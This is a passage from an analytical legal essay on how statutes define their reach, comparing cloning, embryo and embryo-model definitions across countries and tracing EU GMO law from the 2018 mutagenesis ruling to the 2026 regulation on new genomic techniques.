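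The regulations cover two techniques. In the first, an embryologist takes the chromosomes out of the mother's unfertilised egg, puts them into a donor's egg whose own chromosomes have been removed, and then fertilises it. In the second, the embryologist fertilises both eggs and moves the two pronuclei, the packets of DNA from the egg and the sperm, from the mother's egg to the donor's. The second technique closely resembles the procedure that section 3(3)(d) had prohibited, because the 1990 Act counted an egg in the process of fertilisation as an embryo. The old ban had never applied to the cloning method that people feared, but if Parliament had kept it, lawyers could have argued that it outlawed a treatment for disease.

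The regulations set out each procedure step by step, so the exemption depends on both technique and purpose. A clinic would need new regulations to use a third way of moving the DNA, even to treat the same disease. Using one of the two approved techniques for another purpose, such as helping an older woman conceive, would also be outside the exemption. Ministers cannot use the power to allow the editing of nuclear genes. Parliament would have to pass another Act to allow that.

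The HFEA licensed the Newcastle clinic to offer mitochondrial donation in 2017 and approves each patient separately. In 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight children, all by the second technique.

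## Defining clones and embryos by what they are or could become

Germany's Embryo Protection Act, passed in 1990, bans an outcome, whereas a British law of the same year banned one way of moving a nucleus. The German Act makes it a crime to create a human embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a foetus, or a living or dead person. The clause does not mention nuclei or eggs, so the method used to clone Dolly did not obviously fall outside it. But German lawyers still argued over the words "same" and "embryo". A cloned embryo gets its mitochondrial DNA from the egg, so its genetic information may not be "the same" as the donor's. The Act also describes an embryo as a fertilised egg, and nuclear transfer involves no fertilisation.

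### What counts as a genetic copy

Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002*, drafted after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, defines a clone as a human embryo that is "a genetic copy of another living or dead human". Singapore's *Human Cloning and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2004* uses the same words. The legal news service Mondaq reported that Singapore adapted its law from the Australian one.

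Taken strictly, the phrase would cover few clones. Nuclear transfer copies the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes in a human cell's nucleus, but not the 37 genes in its mitochondria. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2025), in *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice*, point out that some women could supply the egg for their own clone, which would then match them in its mitochondrial genes too. Everyone else would need a donor's egg. A few random mutations would also separate any clone from the original. A ban on exact copies would therefore come closest to covering women who cloned themselves with their own eggs, and would not cover men.

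Both statutes deal with this in a separate subsection. A prosecutor has to prove only that the embryo copies the set of genes in the nuclei of someone's cells, so mitochondrial genes are irrelevant. The copy need not be identical, so random mutations or a little gene editing would not be a defence. Neither statute specifies how much editing would make the embryo no longer a copy, and the phrase "virtually identical" in Arkansas's law leaves the same question open.

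The definition excludes any embryo that results from a human sperm fertilising a human egg. This protects fertility clinics but would also have exempted split embryos, so the drafters added that a split embryo does not count as a product of fertilisation. However, if a clinic splits an embryo and freezes both halves, the halves may not count as copies of "another living or dead human". The German clause avoids this problem because it includes copies of "another embryo".

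The copy clause mattered less in Australia than its wording suggests, because the 2002 Act also made it a crime to create a human embryo by any process other than fertilisation. That offence covers nuclear transfer whether or not the resulting embryo counts as a copy. The copy clause added split embryos and carried a longer maximum sentence, 15 years instead of 10. It matters more in Singapore, where the list of prohibited embryos is much shorter and doesn't include embryos made without fertilisation, although regulations can add to it.

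### A child with one genetic parent

People who want to ban cloning often object to more than copying. In October 2004 a Singaporean minister, Sadasivan (2004), gave a speech entitled *The Asexual Reproduction of Humans* about the new Act. If the worry is about one person having a child alone, it applies equally to a child made from one person's lab-grown egg and sperm. Muralidharan and Savulescu call this solo reproduction, and the child a "solone".

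Solo reproduction is riskier than cloning in one respect. Suppose that a harmful version of a gene causes a severe disease only in people with two copies of it. A healthy carrier's clone would be another healthy carrier. A solone would have a 1/4 chance of the disease, because the egg and the sperm would each have a 1/2 chance of carrying the harmful version. For a parent who carries n harmful versions of this kind, on different chromosomes, the chance that the child has at least one of the diseases is:

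1 − (3/4)ⁿ

The risk is 25% for one harmful version of a gene and 44% for two. Muralidharan and Savulescu cite an average of one or two per person and put the risk at 24% or higher if nobody screens the embryos. Genetic testing could lower this risk, especially because a laboratory could make many embryos to choose from.

A solone is not a copy and begins with fertilisation, so neither the copy clauses nor Australia's separate ban on embryos made without fertilisation applies. Muralidharan and Savulescu attribute the gap mostly to a failure to foresee lab-grown eggs and sperm. They do not want legislatures to close it, and argue that ordinary safety rules can deal with the risks. Even without a ban, a Singaporean clinic would need official approval to offer the service.

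They also list the United States among the countries that ban cloning, and quote the "Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2003", a bill by Dave Weldon that never became law. But their point about wording holds for states such as Arkansas, whose definition requires "asexual" reproduction.

Whether this is a gap depends on why a legislature banned cloning. A solone would not grow up as the later twin of a parent, so objections about living in someone else's shadow mostly don't apply. Objections about safety or having a single genetic parent still apply. A legislature with those concerns could ban embryos whose egg and sperm come from the same person, and a genetic test could easily detect such an embryo.

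Australia does count an embryo's genetic parents, but only to set a maximum. Its 2002 Act banned embryos with genetic material from more than two people, which ruled out mitochondrial donation because the egg donor's mitochondria contain DNA. This made a treatment for disease illegal because of the same 37 genes that a court must ignore when deciding whether an embryo is a copy. In 2022, Parliament allowed clinics to seek licences for the treatment, and the exceptions now appear throughout the text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2022).

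### Defining an embryo by its potential

A copy clause covers only human embryos, so its scope also depends on how the statute defines an embryo. Singapore's cloning Act defines one as a live embryo with a human genome, up to eight weeks after two pronuclei appear or after "the initiation of its development by other means". Australia used almost the same words in 2002. Both definitions cover any method of starting development, but they work only if readers already know what an embryo is.

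In 2006, after a review of the Act, the Australian Parliament adopted a two-part definition of an embryo. A fertilised egg becomes an embryo at its first cell division. Anything that began in another way is an embryo if it has a human nuclear genome, has started organised development, and has the "potential to develop" at least until the primitive streak appears. The streak is a band of cells that forms at about day 15, just before the embryo lays down its main layers of tissue.

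Under the two parts of the definition, a fertilised egg with a fatal chromosome fault is an embryo as soon as it divides, whereas anything else must have the potential to reach a set stage of development. NHMRC's *Human Embryo*, a discussion paper from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, considered whether an embryo must have the potential for a live birth. The Lockhart Review had proposed "up to, or beyond, 14 days", according to Parliament of Australia's *The Lockhart Review Recommendations*. Parliament chose a stage of development instead of a number of days, which proved useful for embryo models because they have no day of fertilisation to count from.

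The Dutch Embryo Act of 2002 sets a later endpoint. Its definition covers any cell or connected group of cells with "the capacity to develop into a human being" (quoted in Holm, 2025, *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*). Japan's cloning law similarly refers to cells that can develop into an individual in the womb.

Other legislatures kept fertilisation as the test. Spain's assisted reproduction law of 2006 refers to the cells that result when a fertilised egg divides. *What counts as an embryo?* (Sawai, Ishida and colleagues, 2026), a survey of six Asian jurisdictions, also found definitions based on fertilisation in South Korea and Taiwan, but no statutory definition in China or Malaysia.

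Two embryo models show how much it matters whether a law defines embryos by what they are or by what they could become. A blastoid resembles an embryo of about a week, just before it implants in the womb, and contains versions of all three cell types found at that stage, including those that would form the placenta. A gastruloid has the main layers of body tissue, which an ordinary embryo forms only after the primitive streak appears, but no cells that could make a placenta.

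The table applies each definition to both models and, for comparison, to an embryo made by nuclear transfer. The Swedish entry follows *Beyond integration* (Luijkx, Ashtar and colleagues, 2026), a review of how scientists and regulators judge the potential of embryo models.

| Law | Main test | Cloned embryo | Blastoid | Gastruloid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Potential to reach the primitive streak stage | Covers | Covers, according to the regulator | Does not cover the one the regulator has considered |
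| Netherlands | "capacity to develop into a human being" | Covers | Disputed | Does not cover |
| Japan | Able to develop into an individual in the womb | Covers, in a special category | Does not cover at present | Does not cover at present |
| Singapore | Development started by fertilisation or "other means" | Covers | Unclear | Unclear |
| United Kingdom | "a live human embryo" | Covers, since *Quintavalle* | Does not cover, the regulator assumes | Does not cover, the regulator assumes |
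| US funding rider | An organism derived by "any other means" | Covers | Covers, if it is an "organism" | Covers, if it is an "organism", which is less likely |
| Germany (1990 Act) | A fertilised egg | Disputed | Probably does not cover | Does not cover |
| Spain | A fertilised egg | Separate rules | Does not cover | Does not cover |
| South Korea and Taiwan | A fertilised egg | Separate rules | Does not cover | Does not cover |
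| Sweden | A fertilised egg, or an egg after nuclear transfer | Covers | Does not cover | Does not cover |

Sweden's law covers one new technique, nuclear transfer, but none that came later. The American rider describes methods most broadly. It includes anything derived from ordinary body cells, so it could cover an embryo model grown from skin cells. The question is then whether a blastoid is an organism.

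The British definition depends on the ordinary meaning of "embryo". *Quintavalle* brought cloned embryos under the Act, but *Regulating embryo models in the UK* argues that embryo models would be a harder case, because nobody in 2003 doubted that a cloned embryo was an embryo. Ministers could extend the word to models by regulations, but they have never used this power. Any model they named would need the same strict licence as an ordinary embryo.

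Holm thinks the Dutch definition plausibly covers some embryo models. Luijkx and colleagues conclude that it covers none at present, because nobody can ethically test whether a human model could become a person and no animal model has developed to birth. The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. If a model counts as an embryo only once someone has shown its potential, the Dutch law will not apply to any model for a long time.

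### Australia's decisions on two models

In June 2020 a laboratory at Monash University in Melbourne told the Embryo Research Licensing Committee, Australia's regulator, that it had produced embryo-like structures from adult skin cells. It called them iBlastoids and had grown them for no more than 11 days. NHMRC's *Regulation of research involving human embryos and embryo-like structures in Australia* (2023) reports that the laboratory stopped making them in July, and that in October the committee decided that the iBlastoids were human embryos and that the work needed a licence. The committee had to develop an application form for such research, and it issued the licence in October 2022.

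In guidance on the NHMRC website, the committee interprets "organised development of a biological entity" as requiring an "intact conceptus", an entity that could form all the parts of a normal embryo, including the placenta and the amnion (the sac around the foetus). The committee judged that the iBlastoid met this requirement because it had an outer layer like the one that forms the placenta and an inner group of cells like those that form the body and the yolk sac.

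In 2023 the committee considered a gastruloid and decided that it was not an embryo, because it lacked some of the supporting tissues. A scientist therefore needs a licence to make a structure that resembles a week-old embryo, but not to make the gastruloid, whose tissues resemble those of an older embryo. This makes more sense if the law is about things that might become a person than if it is about how far human tissue has developed, which the primitive streak usually marks.

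The phrase "intact conceptus" does not appear in the statute. The committee interpreted the Act according to its purpose, and said this reading allows useful research on structures that lack some of an embryo's cell types. It also said that ruling out any prospect of sentience was particularly important.

BioNews' *The empirical embryo* criticises the decision to count models as embryos, arguing that most of them cannot reach the primitive streak stage. It jokes that in Australia they "now gastrulate in law, if not in fact". (Gastrulation is the process that begins when the streak forms.) The committee's guidance accepts that a model can meet the test without forming a streak, because it treats the streak as the mark of a stage that a model might reach by another route. That reading is possible, but it weakens the one part of the definition that a scientist could check under a microscope.

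The committee also departs from the literal wording of the 14-day limit. The Act makes it a crime to develop an embryo outside the body "for a period of more than 14 days". For models, the committee applies the limit at the stage an ordinary embryo reaches on day 14, however long the model takes to get there. Some models reach it after about eight days in culture. The committee can impose this limit as a licence condition, but a court might well refuse to convict an unlicensed scientist of the 14-day offence if their model passed that stage on day nine.

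In *Should Australian laws regulating embryo research be reformed?*, Ghinea, Rudge and colleagues (2025) want Parliament to reconsider the definition. Co-author Dianne Nicol chaired the committee from 2018 to 2024.

An iBlastoid has the nuclear genes of the person who gave the skin cells, and no sperm fertilised an egg to make it. If it is a human embryo, it also appears to be a "human embryo clone", and anyone who put one in a woman's body could go to prison for 15 years. The Arkansas definition would not cover this act because no egg is involved. Sawai and colleagues report that scholars in Singapore have raised a similar possibility under Singapore's law.

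### A test that nobody may carry out

The direct way to test whether an embryo model could become a person would be to transfer it to a womb. That would expose the woman and any resulting child to unacceptable risks, and guidelines in many countries forbid it. Scientists know that ordinary embryos have this potential because some of them become children. They infer the same of cloned human embryos from the births of Dolly and other cloned mammals. No such evidence exists for embryo models, because the animal models that researchers have transferred to wombs have produced no offspring.

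An earlier endpoint, such as Australia's, makes the test easier to apply, because a scientist can watch for the primitive streak stage in a dish. But the scientist may discover only after growing the model that it was an embryo from the start and that the experiment needed a licence.

Luijkx and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "potential". The first is that a thing could become a person under some set of conditions, so a skin cell might qualify because a laboratory could reprogram it. The second is that the thing is likely to become a person, but then a statute would need to set a minimum probability, and many healthy-looking embryos fail to develop. The third is a built-in tendency that exists even if the surroundings never allow it to show, like an acorn's tendency to become an oak. Many philosophers who think embryos deserve protection rely on this third meaning, but no instrument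 measures the tendency directly.

Indirect measures start with how closely a model resembles an embryo. Luijkx and colleagues find that expert bodies look at which cell types a model contains, how they are arranged, and whether they work together as they would in an embryo. For blastoids, the obvious measure is the grading system that fertility clinics use to choose embryos. An embryologist scores how far the embryo has expanded and how its inner cells and outer layer look. The review suggests also measuring metabolism, gene activity, the timing of development, and the regular swelling and collapse of the central cavity.

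These benchmarks can show that a model is like an embryo, but they are weak evidence of what it could become. Even among patients under 35, only 54.5% of single-embryo transfers lead to a live birth, although clinics pick the best embryos they have. Stem cells grown for a long time can also lose chemical marks on their DNA that later development needs, and a model with this fault could look normal under the microscope. Models in the same batch also differ. Often only a fraction have the intended structure, so a regulator would have to decide whether to classify each model or the whole batch.

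In 2023 the biologist Nicolas Rivron and colleagues proposed a new legal definition of an embryo and two "tipping points" at which an embryo model should start to count as one. The definition covers human cells "supported by elements fulfilling extra-embryonic and uterine functions" that together could form a foetus (quoted in BioNews, *New legal definition of embryo proposed*), and would exclude every model that existed at the time. One tipping point is evidence that human models develop in the dish as embryos do. The other is evidence that similar models made from animal cells can grow into live, fertile animals.

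Holm objects that these signals may come too late. Once scientists see that a human model develops exactly as an embryo does, they have already made what the law was supposed to control. The animal evidence gives a warning only if animal models stay ahead of human ones, and nothing guarantees that.

Holm also asks what counts as the same model. A laboratory might take a model that cannot implant and replace its outer layer with one from an ordinary embryo. In 2024 Chinese scientists reported that they had used such a replacement to produce a healthy cloned monkey, after standard cloning had mostly failed. A small change of method can therefore give a structure new potential, and a regulator's decision about the old version would not settle the status of the new one. Rivron's definition creates a further complication because it includes the functions of the womb. Read literally, it might exclude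 even an ordinary embryo in a dish until someone provided a womb or a substitute.

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, classified embryo models by their potential. "Integrated" models contained the tissues needed for further development, and "non-integrated" models did not. Scientists then found that some models could form intricate structures without tissues the society had thought essential, and the society dropped the distinction in its 2025 guidelines. BioNews' *Expanded oversight of embryo model research recommended* reported that the society revised its definition of an embryo model and widened the oversight it recommends. All three-dimensional models now need some form of review, and nobody may transfer one to a womb or try to grow one to viability outside the body. Because these restrictions apply whatever a model's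 potential, the society no longer has to predict what it could become.

### Unfertilised eggs in European patent law

A test of potential can still work when there is clear biological evidence that the potential is absent. A 1998 EU directive forbids patents on uses of human embryos "for industrial or commercial purposes" but does not define an embryo. The EU Court of Justice had to define one in *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (2011), a case about a German scientist's patent on nerve cells derived from embryonic stem cells. It held that an embryo is anything "capable of commencing the process of development of a human being", including fertilised eggs, eggs after nuclear transfer, and unfertilised eggs stimulated to divide.

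Including unfertilised eggs was a mistake about biology. Some human genes work only if they come from the father, and others only if they come from the mother. An egg that divides without sperm starts to develop much as an embryo does, but it stops because it has no paternal copies and cannot form a proper placenta.

An American company, International Stem Cell Corporation, wanted British patents on methods that used such eggs. The British patent office refused, and the High Court in London asked the EU court whether an egg that could never become a person was an embryo. In *International Stem Cell* (2014) the EU court narrowed its definition. To be an embryo, an unfertilised egg must have "the inherent capacity of developing into a human being", and national courts must decide whether it does using current scientific knowledge.

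The court corrected its definition after about three years, and no legislature had to act. It could do this because the parties agreed about the science and because judges had written the definition. The case concerned only patents, so nobody risked prison under the broader reading.

The 2014 ruling allows for further change because its test is what the egg can do "in itself", without further intervention. In 2022 researchers in Shanghai altered the chemical marks on genes in unfertilised mouse eggs and produced a mouse that lived to adulthood. If the method ever worked in humans, a treated egg could count as an embryo although an untreated one would not.

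### The case for keeping fertilisation as the line

If a statute defines embryos by fertilisation, scientists know before they start whether their work involves embryos. The definition covers a scientist who mixes eggs and sperm but not one who starts from stem cells, and neither has to predict what the cells might become. This is a considerable advantage when people can be imprisoned for breaking the law.

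Some expert bodies also think an embryo model's origin matters in itself. The French biomedicine agency's advisory council argues that embryo models cannot be equivalent to embryos because scientists make them from stem cells, for research rather than to have children. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants Parliament to exclude models from the legal definition of an embryo and regulate them under separate rules, according to BioNews' *Governance and law reform proposals for stem cell based embryo models*. It would keep this distinction even if scientists could no longer tell models from embryos.

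The obvious objection is that two indistinguishable things would then have different legal status, which Holm considers incompatible with consistent regulation. BioNews' *Are human embryo models embryos?* raises the concern that people could use the word "model" to get round laws on embryos. A British code of practice for researchers takes the opposite view from the Nuffield Council. It says that if a model could very likely develop fully in a womb, scientists should stop calling it a model and treat it as an embryo.

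The argument from origin is also weaker for cloned embryos than for embryo models. Cloned embryos do not come from fertilisation either, and scientists usually make them for research, yet few people would leave them unregulated. Countries that define embryos by fertilisation have had to add separate rules for nuclear transfer. Lab-grown eggs and sperm cause the reverse problem, because a fertilisation test would treat a solone's embryo as an ordinary embryo.

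Even so, a fertilisation test can work if a second rule covers what it leaves out. Japan does not define embryos by fertilisation, but it has a second rule of this kind for embryo models, which it does not currently treat as embryos. Since April 2026 its guidelines have required an ethics review and a notice to the ministry for all research on human embryo models. They set no maximum time in culture, but scientists must justify the time they need, and nobody may put a model in a human or animal womb. China's 2025 guidelines also forbid implantation. South Korea and Taiwan have a fertilisation test and no specific rules for models, so their embryo laws would not apply to a blastoid even if it could develop to birth.

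## European GMO law: from how a plant was made to what was changed

European law on genetically modified organisms began in 1990 with a definition by exclusion, an approach the British Parliament later used against cloning. The definition covered every way of altering genes that does not occur in nature, so it applied automatically to new methods. Its exemptions, however, named specific techniques. One was "mutagenesis", a word that scientists later applied to gene editing as well, and breeders, campaigners and governments argued for years over whether the exemption covered gene editing too.

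### An open definition and three lists

*Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) replaced the 1990 law and kept its definition almost unchanged. A GMO is any organism, except a human being, whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating ...". Recombination is the reshuffling of DNA between chromosomes. Three lists in the annexes classify particular techniques.

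| List | Techniques on it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I A, part 1 | Inserting DNA that someone has joined together outside the organism; injecting genetic material directly; fusing cells by methods that do not occur naturally | Counts as genetic modification |
| Annex I A, part 2 | In vitro fertilisation; natural processes by which bacteria exchange DNA; multiplying a plant's sets of chromosomes | Does not count as genetic modification |
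| Annex I B | Mutagenesis; fusing cells of plants that breeders could also cross | Counts as genetic modification, but the directive does not apply |

The first list is open-ended, because the law defines genetic modification as occurring "at least" through the techniques on it. Techniques on the other two lists lose their favourable treatment if they involve recombinant nucleic acid molecules, meaning DNA or RNA that someone has joined from different sources.

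Anyone who wants to release a GMO needs an environmental risk assessment and then permission, and must afterwards label, trace and monitor the product. Since 2015, EU countries have also been able to ban growing an approved GMO on their territory. In 2018, when the Court of Justice of the European Union first ruled on new forms of mutagenesis, European farmers grew only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize.

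### Technique alone, or technique and result

Suppose a breeder uses a gene-editing tool to change one letter of a tomato's DNA, a change that could also arise by chance when a plant cell copies its DNA. If "way" in the definition refers only to the technique, the tomato is a GMO, because no such tool operates in nature. If it also refers to the result, the tomato is not a GMO, because the change can occur naturally.

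Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, defended the first reading in a legal dossier (2018). An interviewee in the trade magazine Seed World defended the second and said that many legal and technical assessments had followed the same reasoning. Sweden's Board of Agriculture had reached a similar conclusion in 2015, when it told researchers that some plants edited with CRISPR, the most widely used gene-editing tool, were not GMOs.

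The lists favour the first reading. They consist almost entirely of techniques, and the exemption for mutagenesis would be largely unnecessary under the second reading, since radiation causes many of the same changes that occur naturally. The directive's aim of protecting health and the environment gives some support to the second reading, because two identical plants pose the same risk in the same field.

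### Why the exemption made sense in 1990

Biologists discovered in the 1920s that X-rays cause mutations, and in the 1940s that some chemicals do too. Plant breeders took up both. They treat thousands of seeds, grow them, and keep the few plants in which a random change is useful. Golden Promise, a barley that Scottish distillers used for decades, came from seeds exposed to gamma rays in the 1950s. By 1990 people had been eating such crops for a generation, and bringing them under the new law would have required risk assessments of food already on sale.

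Naming the technique was therefore a reasonable way to exempt plants bred by mutagenesis. Breeders knew what the word meant, and it described a group of plants with a long record. Molecular biologists had used site-directed mutagenesis since 1978 to change chosen letters of DNA in a test tube, but breeders could not yet do this routinely in a crop's own chromosomes.

Gene editing changed that. Researchers first used it in plants in 2005, with enzymes that were laborious to design, and CRISPR made it cheap after 2012. In CRISPR, a short piece of RNA guides an enzyme to cut the DNA at a chosen place. When the cell repairs the cut, it often loses or gains a few letters of DNA. Such a change is a mutation, so scientists called the method "targeted mutagenesis", and it arguably belonged on the list of exempt techniques.

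### The ruling of July 2018

In 2015 Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight associations challenged a French rule that exempted all mutagenesis. They were worried about crops that tolerate weedkillers. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, asked the Court of Justice whether the exemption covered every technique of mutagenesis or only some, whether a member state could regulate the exempt ones itself, and whether the exemption was still valid after so much technical change.

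Before the judges decide such a case, an adviser called an Advocate General proposes an answer. Michal Bobek gave his in January 2018. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-528/16* (2018), he agreed with the campaigners that a plant made by mutagenesis can be a GMO, since otherwise it would not have needed an exemption. But he thought a general category such as "mutagenesis" should include whatever techniques belong to it at the time of the dispute. He found nothing in the directive's history or structure to suggest that legislators meant only the techniques that were safe in 2001.

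Courthouse News quotes Bobek objecting to "frozen" meanings. He gave "vehicle" as an example of a word whose meaning courts routinely update. He also doubted that judges could apply a test of what was safe and routine in 2001. They would have to classify a technique that only a few laboratories used at the time, or one that breeders had modified slightly in 2005 using research from the 1980s. He thought the campaigners wanted the Court to redraft the directive.

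Bobek's answer would not have exempted every edited plant, because he kept the condition about recombinant nucleic acid. Scientists often edit a plant by inserting recombinant DNA that codes for the CRISPR enzyme, then breeding that DNA out later. Others put the enzyme and its RNA guide straight into the cell. Two plants with the same DNA could therefore have had different legal statuses depending on how the enzyme got into the cell.

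On 25 July 2018 the Court took a different view of the exemption. It first adopted the technique-alone reading of the definition, holding that the products of mutagenesis are GMOs because mutagenesis alters genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally. The exemption lists "mutagenesis", and the judges found that this wording did not settle which kinds the legislators had meant.

The Court turned to recital 17, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the directive. It refers to techniques that have conventionally been used for various purposes and have "a long safety record". Testbiotech points out that the same recital was already in the 1990 law, when the only techniques that matched this description were mutagenesis by radiation or chemicals and some forms of cell fusion. Bobek had treated the recital as background to the list, but the Court made it a test that each technique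 must pass.

The Court then considered the directive's purpose. The French court had reported that the risks of the new techniques might prove similar to those of inserting foreign genes. The Court added that they could produce modified varieties "at a rate and in quantities quite unlike" those of random mutagenesis. It reasoned that exempting them without any assessment would defeat the aim of protecting health and the environment, and would disregard the precautionary principle, which allows the EU to act before a risk is certain. It also held that exemptions must be read strictly. It concluded that the exemption did not extend to techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. It let member states regulate the exempt techniques within the limits of EU law, and saw no need to rule on the directive's validity.

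In both this case and *Quintavalle*, the British cloning case, the court chose the reading that kept a new method regulated. In *Quintavalle* that meant applying an old statute to the new method, while here it meant refusing to give "mutagenesis" its modern meaning, which would have freed the new method from control. The purpose of the law therefore explains the two results better than any general rule about whether old words take new meanings.

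The safety-record test has a sound basis, because long use is evidence about risks that nobody has measured directly. It is harder to defend as a permanent rule, because the Court did not say how a newer technique could establish a safety record, and its reference to 2001 suggests that decades of safe use elsewhere might not be enough.

### The same cabbage before and after

The judgment made gene-edited plants subject to the full directive. The legal blog *EU Law Analysis* (2018), citing the journal *Nature*, reports the reaction of Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist with an edited cabbage in the garden. "It's still the same plant," Jansson said, but it had not been a GMO the day before the ruling and now it was. Jansson wondered whether the cabbage would have to be removed.

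Other scientists called the decision absurd. A breeder could irradiate seeds, cause thousands of unknown changes and sell the result without a risk assessment, but needed an assessment for a gene-edited plant with a single change at a known place. Supporters of the ruling could reply that the radiation method had been in use for about ninety years and gene editing in plants for only thirteen, and that the precision of gene editing also makes it possible to combine many changes in ways that random methods would hardly ever produce.

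### Random mutagenesis in cell culture

The ruling also led to a dispute over random mutagenesis. Breeders apply radiation or chemicals to seeds or whole plants, but also to plant cells in a dish, from which they regrow a plant. In 2020 the Conseil d'État inferred from the 2018 judgment that random mutagenesis in cell culture was not exempt, because it had developed mostly since 2001. The French government did not carry out the decision, partly because the European Commission opposed treating the two forms of mutagenesis differently. The campaigners returned to court seeking a financial penalty, and the Conseil d'État again referred the matter to the EU Court of Justice.

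The Court of Justice of the European Union answered on 7 February 2023 in case C-688/21. According to its *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023), a variation on an established technique loses the exemption if its new features are likely to cause genetic changes that differ in nature or rate from those the established technique causes. Any stricter rule would have made the exemption nearly useless, because breeders constantly adjust their methods. Growing cells in a dish does not by itself disqualify a technique, since the directive already excludes other techniques that may involve it. Random mutagenesis in cell culture therefore remained exempt.

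A court still started with the technique, but now also had to compare results. Someone who changes an old method has to know what kinds of mutations the change causes and how often.

Spranger (2023), a law professor, drew a more restrictive lesson in *Ad hoc expert opinion on the judgment of the European Court*, written for Germany's nature conservation agency. Spranger argued that if even an established technique can create new risks in a new setting, nobody may assume that a new technique is harmless because it makes only small changes. Spranger also thought that ordinary legislation could hardly loosen the Court's reading, because the Court had tied it so closely to the precautionary principle, which is part of the EU treaties. Three years later the EU's legislators adopted a law based largely on the size and number of changes.

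### A method that leaves no trace

A laboratory can usually recognise a traditional GM crop. The inserted gene comes from another species, and a standard test can detect the unique sequence where it joins the plant's own DNA. If an edit only removes three letters of a gene, a test can find the deletion when the analyst knows where to look, but it cannot show that editing caused it, because radiation or a natural copying error could have removed the same letters.

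The EU's network of GMO laboratories confirmed in a 2023 report that if two products have identical DNA, no analytical method can show that one came from gene editing and the other from ordinary breeding. Regulators enforcing a definition based on technique then have to rely on paperwork. Inspectors can check a European breeder's records, but grain shipped from a country that does not register edited crops may come with none.

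Spranger rejects the conclusion that the law was inapplicable for lack of detection methods. He argues that some companies did little to develop such methods and then cited their absence as a reason not to enforce the rules. This is a fair point about legal duty, since many laws, including tax law, depend on honest declarations. But without a detection method, an inspector still cannot tell whether the law covers an unlabelled sack of soybeans.

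### What Regulation 2026/1388 counts

In November 2019 the EU's member governments asked the Commission for a study of novel genomic techniques. The study, published in April 2021, concluded that the GMO rules were not fit for plants made by some of these techniques. The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023, and on 17 June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 2026/1388, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). It divides the plants it covers into two categories. Category 1 plants are treated as equivalent to conventional ones and are exempt from almost all GMO law. Category 2 plants remain subject to GMO law, but their risk assessment is lighter and more flexible.

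To qualify for category 1, a plant must pass several tests. First, it must be an "NGT plant", which depends on the technique used to make it. The breeder must have used targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, or cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from the same species or one that breeders can cross with it. The Regulation calls this shared DNA the gene pool for conventional breeding. If any DNA from outside the gene pool remains in the plant, such as the gene for the CRISPR enzyme, the plant is an ordinary GMO. If the breeder used such DNA but removed it before the release, the plant can still qualify as an NGT plant.

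Annex I then limits the changes themselves. It counts in nucleotides, the single letters of DNA.

| Change | Limit for category 1 |
|---|---|
| Inserting or substituting letters by targeted mutagenesis | 20 nucleotides for each change |
| Deleting letters | Any length |
| Changes by targeted mutagenesis within one protein-coding sequence | Three, not counting the parts of a gene that do not code for protein |
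| Inserting or substituting a continuous sequence from the gene pool | Any length, if it does not interrupt one of the plant's genes or the resulting combination already exists in the gene pool |
| Reversing or moving a stretch of the plant's own DNA | Any length, on the same condition |
| All changes together | 20 per monoploid genome, meaning per basic set of chromosomes |

Under the last test, a plant cannot be in category 1 if the traits its developer intended to give it include tolerance to herbicides or production of "a known insecticidal substance". The developer has to declare that the intended traits include neither, and supply scientific evidence of how the changes relate to those traits. Read literally, the exclusion would not apply to a plant edited to survive drought that turned out to tolerate a herbicide too. A plant that makes a previously undescribed insecticide might also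 escape the exclusion, because the substance has to be "known".

The Regulation combines all the kinds of definition in one rule. The technique used to make a plant determines whether it is eligible for consideration, and the altered DNA and intended trait determine whether it qualifies. Each additional test leaves more plants under the old law. The numerical limits are proxies for resemblance to conventional plants, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

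### A tomato that passes and an oilseed rape that fails

In 2017 researchers in Norwich and Tübingen described a tomato they called Tomelo. They had used CRISPR to delete 48 letters of DNA from a gene that powdery mildew, a fungal disease, needs to infect the plant. They then bred out the DNA that made the CRISPR enzyme.

Tomelo would pass each test. CRISPR is targeted mutagenesis, and no foreign DNA remains. The change is a deletion, so its length is irrelevant. It is the only change in that gene, and one change is far below the limit for the whole plant. Resistance to mildew is not an excluded trait. Some tomatoes from South America resist mildew because of a natural 19-letter deletion in the same gene. If the researchers had instead inserted 21 letters of their own design, the tomato would have gone into category 2.

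A breeder might edit one letter of a gene in oilseed rape so that the plant survives a common group of herbicides. One substitution is well within the limits of Annex I, but the intended trait, herbicide tolerance, is on the excluded list, so the plant goes into category 2. It needs a full authorisation, and its products carry a GMO label.

Farmers already grow oilseed rape with this kind of herbicide tolerance. Breeders obtained it in the 1980s by treating cells in a dish with a chemical. After the 2023 ruling, those plants are exempt from GMO law, but a plant edited to have exactly the same DNA sequence would not be. According to the Regulation's introduction, herbicide-tolerant crops can encourage resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", yet the restriction depends on the technique. Canada bases regulation on the new trait, whatever method produced it.

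### How the limit of 20 grows with the plant

Plants differ in how many sets of chromosomes they carry. A tomato is diploid, with two sets of 12. Bread wheat is hexaploid, with six sets of seven, because three ancestral grasses merged to form it. For a plant with *p* sets, the limit on all changes together is:

20 × *p*

This gives 40 changes for a tomato and 120 for bread wheat. The Regulation's introduction supports this calculation, stating that the total per plant should be proportionate to the number of genome copies.

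It does not settle whether a change on both chromosomes of a matching pair counts once or twice. Breeders usually want the change on both so that the plant passes it on to all its offspring. A breeder could switch off 40 genes in a tomato, with one change each, if such a change counts once, but only 20 if it counts twice. Wheat normally has three versions of each gene, one from each ancestral grass, and a breeder may have to disable all three.

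| | Tomato | Bread wheat |
|---|---|---|
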